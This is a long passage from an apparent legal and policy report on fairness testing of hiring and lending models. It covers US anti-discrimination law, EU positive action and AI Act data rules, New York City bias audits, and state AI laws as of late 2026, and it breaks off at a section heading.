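In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, ranked each person who took its aptitude test against only others in the same racial category. A black applicant and a white applicant with the same number of correct answers could receive different scores. Congress banned this practice, called race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, an employer may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and business necessity is no defence.

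At least in hiring, the ban rules out one of the best-known fairness methods. To achieve equal opportunity, a developer can give each group its own cutoff, so that the same proportion of capable people pass in every group. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, compare this method to race-norming and add that a lender using it would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They also compare it to the University of Michigan's practice of giving applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point admissions scale, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003).

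Greater accuracy doesn't legally justify using race or sex. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company where the number of optional computer science courses predicts performance well for most applicants but hardly at all for minority applicants, who took fewer because they felt alienated in those classes. A model that used each applicant's group could give the courses less weight for minority applicants, making it more accurate and, by many measures, fairer. The law is still an obstacle to such a model. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not charge women more for their pensions, even though women live longer on average.

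An employer can treat close scores as equal if it does so for everyone. The Seventh Circuit accepted this practice, called banding, in a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters, but warned that an employer could not adopt it to make one race's scores look higher.

### What *Ricci* decided

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerns employers that change their decisions after seeing the results by race. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed (25 of 43), compared with 32% of black candidates (6 of 19) and 20% of Hispanic candidates (3 of 15). The impact ratios were 0.54 for black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. Because the city promoted from the top of the list, no black candidate could have filled a vacancy at either rank. The city discarded the results, and 17 white firefighters and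 one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. The low pass rates alone did not meet that standard, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The Court found strong evidence of neither.

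A more lenient justification standard would therefore reduce both an employer's duty to correct a disparity and its freedom to do so. Under the strict reading in *Lanning*, an employer that cannot defend its model's cutoff has good evidence that it would lose a lawsuit, and so a good reason to withdraw the results. Under the Justice Department's 2026 reading, common tests are presumptively job related, so an employer would almost never have that evidence.

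The Court added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven acted after its candidates had spent months studying for the exams. This suggests that a developer has the most freedom before a model scores any real applicants. An employer that replaces its model between hiring rounds takes nothing from anyone, but one that rescores its current applicants because it dislikes the racial results is in much the same position as New Haven.

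### Is race-aware training disparate treatment?

A developer applies a fairness constraint at the design stage, while training the model, but race influences the formula that the employer later applies. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this is disparate treatment, and scholars disagree.

Computer scientists often assume that any use of a protected characteristic is disparate treatment. Xiang and Raji reply that courts ask whether discriminatory intent motivated the decision, and they doubt that the concept applies at all to the non-human parts of a system. Under this view, a developer who uses race to remove a bias has a good argument that this is not disparate treatment. But Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, point out that Title VII's main ban covers decisions made "because of" race and does not expressly mention intent. They want courts and agencies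 to allow some fairness techniques without disparate treatment liability, which implies that employers can't yet count on that protection.

Ho and Xiang are more pessimistic and expect courts to treat most of the leading methods as affirmative action. One possible defence is that race is only one of many factors, but this was also true in *Gratz*, where the university considered grades, test scores and much else. Another is that the model uses race only in training. Ho and Xiang accept that this looks more neutral, but note that such a model can work like one that uses race directly, with a worse combination of accuracy and fairness.

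In the licence example, training could satisfy the same constraint in different ways. It might reduce the disparity by lowering the weight on the licence, which the employer could defend as correcting an excessive preference. It might instead add points for a postcode where many protected applicants live, using the postcode as a substitute for race even though it has nothing to do with the work. A developer should therefore check which weights changed.

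Ho and Xiang suggest a different legal basis, drawn from government contracting cases in which courts have allowed explicit numerical racial preferences when a public body had strong evidence of its own past discrimination and limited the remedy to the resulting harm. If biased ratings from an employer's own managers caused four points of a ten-point gap, the employer could correct those four points. This approach gives organisations a reason to investigate their past, but separating the causes of a disparity is difficult, and few developers have the data to do it. Ho and Xiang also wrote mainly about government bodies, and before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

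Private employers might also defend a correction as a voluntary affirmative action plan. In *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for black workers to correct a severe imbalance in skilled jobs. It approved a similar plan for women in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Ho and Xiang cite the legal scholar Jason Bent, who considers such plans the most plausible basis for algorithmic fairness under Title VII. The Court has not overruled either decision, but its current members might not extend them.

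### The federal position since 2025

The Office of Legal Counsel took a much stricter view in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII. It wrote that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it harms members of the group whose share falls. Under this reasoning, constrained training and even choosing between two finished models could be unlawful. In the licence example, accepting a later licence would pass 20 more protected applicants and no fewer comparison applicants. But if the employer had a limited number of jobs, some would go to those protected applicants instead of comparison applicants.

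The Office also questioned whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law. It relied partly on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally. In July 2026, the EEOC withdrew its affirmative action guidelines, which had offered a good-faith defence to employers that followed them. Employers adopting new plans can no longer rely on that defence.

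The Office's view on neutral changes is hard to reconcile with Title VII, which makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can hardly identify such an alternative without comparing racial results. If adopting it because of those results were always disparate treatment, the employer could break the law whether it adopted or refused the alternative. The Office answers that the Constitution limits what Congress can require, and it reads the alternatives step narrowly for the same reason.

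The Office's authority for this point is also mixed. It cites *Callais*, the 2026 voting rights case, but also Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to review a Virginia school's admissions policy. The school had adopted race-neutral criteria partly to increase diversity, and an appeals court had upheld them. The Maryland schools case that the Supreme Court agreed to hear in October 2026 may clarify the law.

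### Why employers may favour older workers

The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people only from being treated worse because they are older. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), a company and a union had agreed to end health benefits for future retirees, except for current workers who were at least 50. Workers in their forties sued, since the Act covers them too. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress was concerned with prejudice against older people.

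The 1991 ban on adjusting scores does not mention age either. An employer may therefore give older applicants a lower pass mark, or protect workers over 50 from a layoff model even if more people in their forties lose their jobs. It may not do the reverse. That creates a problem for the usual parity constraint, which limits the gap in both directions:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | older) − P(Ŷ = 1 | younger)| ≤ c

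If a model happened to favour older applicants because of their experience, this constraint would lower their pass rate, and they could allege disparate treatment. A developer can avoid this by limiting only the gap that harms older people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | younger) − P(Ŷ = 1 | older) ≤ c

State law can be stricter. In 1999, New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed a bank executive to sue over his claim that the bank had fired him at 25 for being too young. An employer hiring there could not safely use different pass marks for different ages.

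The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also lets lenders use an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, so long as age does not count against anyone aged 62 or over.

### Why employers may favour disabled workers

The ADA goes further than the ADEA. Since 2008 it has barred people without a disability from bringing a claim based on their lack of one, so an employer may reserve interviews for disabled applicants or lower their pass mark. The provision does not stop a disabled person from complaining that the employer favoured people with a different disability, so a preference for deaf applicants alone would carry more risk.

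A lower pass mark does not replace reasonable accommodation. If the insurer lowered its pass mark from 30 to 25 for every disabled applicant, the applicant with a tremor would still fail by one question, but the extra time she asked for would let her pass easily.

### Is correction easiest where the law demands it least?

In American hiring, the applicants who can sue over a model's disparate impact are often not the ones for whom an employer may lower the pass mark. In the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, a 60-year-old outside applicant cannot bring a federal disparate impact claim for age discrimination over a hiring model, yet the employer may lower the pass mark for that applicant. A black applicant can bring such a claim for race discrimination anywhere in the country, but no employer may respond by lowering the pass mark for black applicants.

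The rules differ because the statutes protect different people. Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes, so a preference for one group can be unlawful discrimination against another. The ADEA doesn't protect anyone from being considered too young, and the ADA doesn't protect anyone from being disadvantaged for not having a disability. Congress and the courts therefore left employers free to help older workers and people with disabilities, but didn't require equal results.

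The pattern is weaker outside hiring and for milder corrections. Current employees can bring age impact claims, and an employer that has reduced the harm to older workers will find it easier to show that it acted reasonably. Disability law puts little pressure on employers over group averages but a great deal over how they treat individuals. For race, employers can still choose between models before using them, unless courts adopt the Justice Department's view, which would give employers less reason to fear a racial disparity and less freedom to correct one.

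If a developer applies the same parity constraint to every characteristic, that constraint could therefore be unlawful for race and needlessly cautious for age and disability, where the law allows more direct help.

### The limits of positive action in the EU

European lawyers call preferences for a disadvantaged group positive action. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, explain that the equality directives allow but do not require member states to adopt it. Some national laws extend it to private companies and others don't, so a developer has to check each country's law. Without that permission, giving one sex or ethnic group a lower threshold is normally direct discrimination.

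The Court of Justice has been strict about preferences in hiring and promotion. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer considered each candidate individually and could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

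Software that adds five points to every woman's score would fail the *Marschall* test, because nobody considers the men individually. It's also unclear what "equally qualified" means for a model. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who scores 0.90 and a man who scores 0.92. The gap may be smaller than the model's margin of error, but a judge could easily treat the scores as proof that the man was better qualified.

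Measures applied earlier in the process are more likely to be upheld. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court allowed minimum percentages of women based on their share of graduates in each discipline, but still required candidates to be assessed individually. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) infers that developers can more easily justify corrections made before or during training than changes to a finished ranking. It proposes allowing corrections at any stage if people meaningfully review how the system works, because reviewing every changed ranking would often cost too much.

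Weerts and colleagues question whether all these corrections are positive action. If managers' ratings understate women's performance by five points, adding five points would make the ratings more accurate, and so prevent discrimination rather than give women a preference. The dating app Breeze raised a similar issue when it asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act.

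This argument is persuasive when a company can show that its data or predictions are biased. It is weaker when the company knows only that one group passes less often, because the same five points would then be a preference. The company would need evidence of how large the error is, but it has often never seen the work of the people with the lowest scores.

European law also gives developers less room than US law to use age or disability to correct a model. The directives permit positive action for both, but they protect younger workers as well as older ones, so an employer could not rely on reasoning like that in *Cline* to lower the pass mark for older applicants.

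### The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data

In Europe, data protection law also restricts the information developers need to find a disparity before they can correct it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) compares the characteristics protected by the equality directives with the General Data Protection Regulation's special categories, which companies generally may not process. Ethnicity, disability, religion and sexual orientation are on both lists. The directives also protect age and sex, but these are not special categories, so companies can use them more easily.

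A person can give explicit consent, but it is invalid if they cannot refuse freely, as may be the case for a job applicant who fears rejection. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 therefore included an exception that let providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most hiring tools and credit scoring models, but the exception did not cover the employers and banks that use them.

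In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to the Council of the EU. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that the processing should remain strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that condition. It replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists the wider permission as applicable from 2 February 2025, when the opening chapters of the AI Act began to apply.

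A company that relies on Article 4a must meet all of its conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
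- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The ban on sharing may make testing difficult in hiring, where an employer has the applicants' data and a vendor has the model. The employer might have to run the test itself and send the vendor only the overall results. Deleting the personal data could also make it harder to defend against a lawsuit years later, so a company would need to keep a careful record of its tests.

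The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Developers can therefore use the data to look for bias now, before the duty applies. Article 4a creates no such duty for deployers or for developers of other systems. Its permission concerns only data protection, so a developer who lawfully collects applicants' ethnicity could still discriminate unlawfully by using it to set different thresholds.

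### Where the data come from

The simplest method is to ask people. American employers often invite applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form kept separate from the application. Some people decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Mortgage lenders must request this information, but lenders generally may not ask about race for other kinds of credit.

Disability is harder to record. Under the ADA, an employer may ask applicants whether they can perform particular tasks, but it generally may not ask whether they have a disability until it has made a conditional job offer. By then, the model has already rejected the people whose results matter most for correcting it. One exception lets employers ask applicants to disclose a disability voluntarily for affirmative action, and federal contractors have had to ask. In 2025 the Labor Department proposed ending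 that requirement.

A developer without direct answers can infer race from names and addresses. Lenders and regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on who has a surname with data on where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

Suppose 40% of people with a given surname are black and 60% are white, and black people are three times as likely as white people to live in a particular area. For someone with that surname in that area, the estimated chance of being black is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

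Mistakes in these estimates can hide a disparity. In the licence example, suppose the software correctly identifies 400 of the 500 protected applicants and 900 of the 1,000 comparison applicants, and its mistakes are unrelated to who passes:

| | Comparison group: passed | Protected group: passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Inferred groups | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | 160 of 500 (32%) | 0.82 |

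The model now appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule, although its decisions have not changed. In practice, the errors may depend on income or neighbourhood, which could make the disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

European companies can't avoid data protection law by inferring sensitive information instead of collecting it. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, count as sensitive. Public statistics are not always an adequate substitute for data about individuals. Van Bekkum discusses a fraud model for Dutch student grants that used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Ethnicity figures for each postcode describe everyone who lives there, so they may not represent the students who receive grants.

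The US government may soon collect less demographic data itself. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to report the race and sex of their workers in each of ten job categories. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the reports typically cover more than 50 million workers at 73,000 employers. On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the reports.

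The EEOC estimates that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year and argues that sorting workers by race and sex conflicts with Title VII. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups say the agency would lose an important way to find discrimination. The EEOC accepted public comments until 24 August, and no final rule had been reported as of early December.

Ending the reports would have little direct effect on tests of hiring models, because the reports cover current workers, not rejected applicants, and omit age and disability. The Uniform Guidelines' requirement to keep demographic records is more useful for calculating an impact ratio, and DirectEmployers (2026) notes that the July proposal leaves it unchanged. If the EEOC carries out its separate plan to rescind that requirement, employers could still collect the data voluntarily, but many would have less reason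 to.

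## What do AI laws require developers to test and document?

None of the main AI laws on hiring and lending both prescribes a fairness metric for race, age and disability and requires a written justification for any disparity. New York City prescribes a metric, but only for sex, race and ethnicity, and employers there don't have to justify the results. California, New Jersey and Connecticut cover race, age and disability but don't specify which test to use. The EU's AI Act will require the most complete records, but its rules for hiring and credit models don't apply until December 2027.

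| Rule, and status in December 2026 | Who has duties | Groups | Metric | Records | Written justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144: in force | Employers and employment agencies | Sex, race and ethnicity | Impact ratio, with no pass mark | Published audit summary | No |
| California employment regulations: in force | Employers with at least five employees | Race, age, disability and others | None | Automated-decision data, kept for four years | No |
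| New Jersey disparate impact rules: in force | Employers, lenders and others | Race, age, disability and others | None | Enough to answer a claim | Only in response to a claim |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15: partly in force | Mainly employers | Race, age, disability and others | None | Notices to applicants from October 2027 | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189: due to start in January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Not specified | None | Documentation and version history, kept for three years | No |
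| EU AI Act, high-risk rules: from December 2027 | Mainly developers | Groups that EU law protects | Developer chooses | Technical file, kept for ten years | For design choices, not for disparities |

### How New York City measures bias

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A vendor may commission the audit, but the employer remains responsible for it, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

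The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a model's score and an interview equal weight could therefore avoid the audit.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor works out impact ratios, a measure taken from the federal Uniform Guidelines, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of them. Suppose a model produces these results:

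| Group | Passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 325 of 750 (43%) | 1.00 |
| All women | 325 of 750 (43%) | 1.00 |
| All white applicants | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 1.00 |
| All black applicants | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.89 |
| White men | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.80 |
| White women | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Black men | 125 of 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Black women | 75 of 250 (30%) | 0.60 |

An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would find no ratio below 0.8 and miss the model's low pass rate for black women.

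Many tools produce a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole dataset, which can hide a disparity at the employer's cutoff. In the licence example, suppose 520 of the 1,000 comparison applicants and 230 of the 500 protected applicants scored above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.88, even though the ratio at the employer's cutoff is 0.75.

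An auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 30 people in a pool of 1,500. The data can come from several employers that use the same tool, so a published ratio may not describe the applicants of the employer that publishes it.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's final rule, like its 2022 proposal, takes its race and sex categories from the workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC. The EEOC has since proposed to end that report, so the city may eventually have to define the categories itself.

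Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a low one. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the figure would help anyone suing for discrimination. The auditor also doesn't control for job requirements, so the licence model's audit would show the disparity but not that it disappears among people with the same licence status. The employer wouldn't have to explain why it favours the licence.

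### Testing as evidence in California and Connecticut

California doesn't prescribe an anti-bias test, but employers that run none may find it harder to defend themselves. Evidence of testing is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to any available defence, according to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025). A lack of testing is also relevant under the regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, as are the quality, scope and date of any tests, their results and the employer's response. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, overstates this provision by describing the regulations as requiring anti-bias testing.

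The regulations apply to employers with at least five employees, including at least one in California, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*. They cover disparate impact based on characteristics including race, age and disability, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025). They protect applicants as well as employees, so older applicants can bring disparate impact claims under state law, although two federal appeals courts have rejected such claims by applicants under the ADEA.

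The regulations recognise that a tool measuring dexterity or reaction time may discriminate against some people with disabilities, and that the employer may need to provide an accommodation. The insurer's timed test, which the applicant with a tremor failed, raises the same problem.

Testing helps with some defences more than others. In an age case, it can show that the employer considered the effect on older workers, which is one of the EEOC's five considerations. In a race case, it shows that the employer looked for a disparity, but the employer must still prove that the licence is related to job performance.

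Connecticut adopted similar language in 2026. Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* quotes a clause covering the "quality, efficacy, recency and scope" of anti-bias testing, and says it directs courts and the relevant state body to consider that evidence. The law firm Littler says they *may* consider it. The difference could matter to an employer that hopes a court will overlook its failure to test.

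Under changes to Connecticut's discrimination law that took effect on 1 October 2026, employers can't defend a discriminatory decision by arguing that an automated system made it. They will also have to tell applicants and employees about certain automated tools deployed from 1 October 2027, but Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the law doesn't require risk assessments. Only the state attorney general can enforce the notice duties, according to Ogletree Deakins.

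### New Jersey's demand for empirical evidence

New Jersey's rules contain less about testing but more about justification. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) reports that they largely codify the state Supreme Court's three-step framework, in which the claimant must first show that a neutral policy has a disproportionate effect.

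According to the National Law Review, the employer must then provide empirical evidence that its policy is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest. This is much stricter than the rational link that the Office of Legal Counsel would accept under Title VII. An employer that favours licensed applicants would need data showing why it needs the licence, not just a plausible explanation.

*New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026) reports that the state's March 2026 guidance lists driver's licence requirements and automated decision tools among the practices the rules cover. The guidance also makes employers responsible for tools that vendors supply. An employer that waits for a claim before gathering evidence may find that its vendor has changed the model or deleted the data.

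### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required much more. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers would also have had to assess the risk in writing. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that it also removes the impact assessments, and links the change to concerns about overregulation and to federal pressure on state AI laws.

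The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the start. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general proposed detailed rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The enacted text does not require deployers to conduct impact assessments, although Mills writes that they still must.

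Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to tell each deployer the model's purpose, the categories of data used to train it, and its known limitations and risks. The developer must also explain how to use and monitor the model and how a person should review its results. Both the developer and the deployer must keep records for at least three years. These may include version numbers and logs of changes, which would help a claimant identify the model that rejected her.

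The duty to disclose *known* risks gives developers a reason not to look for them. A developer that has measured an impact ratio of 0.75 probably has a risk to disclose, but one that has never compared groups may have nothing to report. California's approach encourages testing, because a lack of it can count against the employer.

Colorado's liability rules partly offset this problem. In a state discrimination case, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. A contract generally can't shift the cost of one company's own discriminatory conduct to the other. A developer that now relies on its customers to cover such claims will therefore have more reason to test its model.

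The law also gives new rights to people a model disadvantages. Within 30 days of a rejection, the deployer must explain the model's role and how to request its name and version and the kinds of personal data it used. The person can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply accept the model's output.

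These rights could help the applicant with a tremor more than New York's audit, which doesn't measure disability. A reviewer who looked at her answers would see that she got nearly all of them right before running out of time.

### Can the federal government override these rules?

Federal officials have tried to displace state AI laws, but Mills reported in October 2026 that there was still no federal AI law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

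The House draft covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase doesn't obviously cover New York's law, which regulates how employers use a tool, or New Jersey's rules, which apply to discrimination of any kind. It seems more likely to cover Colorado's documentation duties for developers.

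President Trump's administration has also tried to use consumer protection law against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July and accepted public comments until July 31. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already repealed in May, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

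Complying with an anti-discrimination law can make a model less accurate, as the FTC assumes, but in the licence example, accepting a later licence reduced the disparity without lowering overall accuracy. The FTC's theory is more persuasive when a vendor gives up substantial accuracy to equalise results and doesn't tell its customers. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) describes the proposal as concerning *undisclosed* objectives. A vendor that disclosed its fairness constraint would therefore have a good defence.

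EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argues that the FTC lacks authority to preempt state laws and hasn't shown why complying with such a law would deceive anyone. Even a final policy statement would give only the agency's view, and courts would decide whether federal law preempts a particular state rule.

### What developers must record under the AI Act

The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include most hiring and credit models, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A model already on the market when the requirements take effect will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, so some tools could remain exempt for years.

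Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They will also have to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. A separate provision of the Act allows some use of sensitive data for this work.

This duty depends on justification because it refers to prohibited discrimination, and a justified disparity is lawful. In the licence example, the developer can easily see that fewer protected applicants hold a licence. But it can't tell whether a model that learns to favour the licence would discriminate unlawfully until someone decides whether the employer can justify that preference. The AI Act provides no test for deciding this.

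The groups Article 10 covers also depend on what a model is used for, because the equality directives protect fewer groups in lending than in hiring. A developer of a credit model could still need to consider age and disability, because the Article also refers more broadly to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on both grounds.

Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act specify the technical documentation a developer must prepare. The developer must record what the model optimises for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. It must describe the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and report accuracy for the specific groups on which the model is meant to be used. It must also include dated and signed test reports, and keep the file for ten years after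 the model goes on the market.

In a good file for the licence model, the developer would explain why it gave the licence so much weight and, if it had considered accepting a later licence, why it decided against this. But the Act does not specify a metric, so the developer could leave out the overall impact ratio of 0.75 and report only the conditional figure.

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank will therefore usually need an assessment for its credit model, while an ordinary private employer won't need one for its hiring model. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them and the plans for human oversight,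 but it doesn't have to explain why a disparity is necessary.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, comes closer to requiring a written justification. Before using automated evaluations to make decisions that significantly affect people, a company must assess in writing whether its data processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. An employer could use that assessment to explain why it needs to favour the licence. But the duty covers the use of personal data, and an employer could satisfy it without comparing results between groups.

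### Will technical standards supply a metric?

Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18283, on managing bias, and prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. Following them would be voluntary.

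International documents more often describe methods for addressing bias than set limits on it. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report, describes several fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds, but doesn't require any of them. Under IEEE 7003, a standard from an engineering association, organisations keep a "bias profile" that records their decisions about bias throughout a system's life.

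A European standard with a numerical limit would be easier to check, but courts might not accept the number. If the standard set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, for example, a model could meet it and still need justification in court. The British rule in *Seymour-Smith* needed justification even with a ratio of 0.89. The presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act, so companies would still have to comply with the equality directives.

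A standard without a limit would leave the choice to developers, but it could require them to explain it. For the licence model, they might have to report the impact ratio both overall and among people with the same licence status, and explain why they treat the licence as legitimate. A court could then reject their reasons and still use the figures.

### Would the records help a court apply the justification standards?

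The records would help most with showing that a disparity exists and least with showing that it is justified:

| Standard | What the court needs to know | Closest record under an AI or state discrimination rule |
|---|---|---|
| Race: business necessity | Whether the model and its cutoff predict good work | Empirical evidence that the employer gathers to answer a New Jersey claim |
| Age: reasonable factor | Whether the employer designed and used the factor sensibly and considered older workers | Anti-bias tests in California or Connecticut, if they cover age |
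| Disability: screen-out and accommodation | Whether this person could do the job with an adjustment | Notes from a human review in Colorado, if the deployer keeps them |
| EU: proportionality | Whether the aim requires the practice and whether a less harmful one would work | The AI Act file on design choices and trade-offs |

For race discrimination claims, an employer's best record would still be a validation study like those described in the Uniform Guidelines. A New York audit can't replace it, because the auditor measures who passes, not how well they do the job. The audit would help a claimant prove the first step of a disparate impact case, but the employer would need its own evidence for the second.

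The AI Act file is more relevant to justification, but the vendor may write it, not the employer that would have to defend using the model. A vendor might favour the licence because it predicts performance across thousands of jobs, while a court would consider whether a particular employer needed it for the job in question, where it might matter very little. The employer would therefore need its own evidence connecting the model's score to that job.

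A rejected applicant may also never see the file. The developer must give it to regulators on request, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain it, but the Act gives applicants no general right to it. New York's audit summary is public but contains far less information.

The raw data kept under California's rules might be more useful to a court than either document. Employers must keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). An expert could use applicants' information and the model's decisions to compare pass rates overall and among licence holders, and to estimate the effect of accepting a later licence. The expert would still need to know applicants' race, age or disability, which the employer may never have recorded.

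## What do developers measure and report in practice?

Developers of hiring tools mostly use the impact ratio to check whether people of different races and sexes pass at similar rates. They publish far less about whether a model predicts good work, which an employer would have to prove if the ratio were low, and they rarely report on age or disability. Developers of general-purpose language models test more characteristics, but their tests don't measure who gets a job. Most of the evidence is American, and it is less clear about why developers report these measures than about which ones they report.

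### What vendors claimed in 2019
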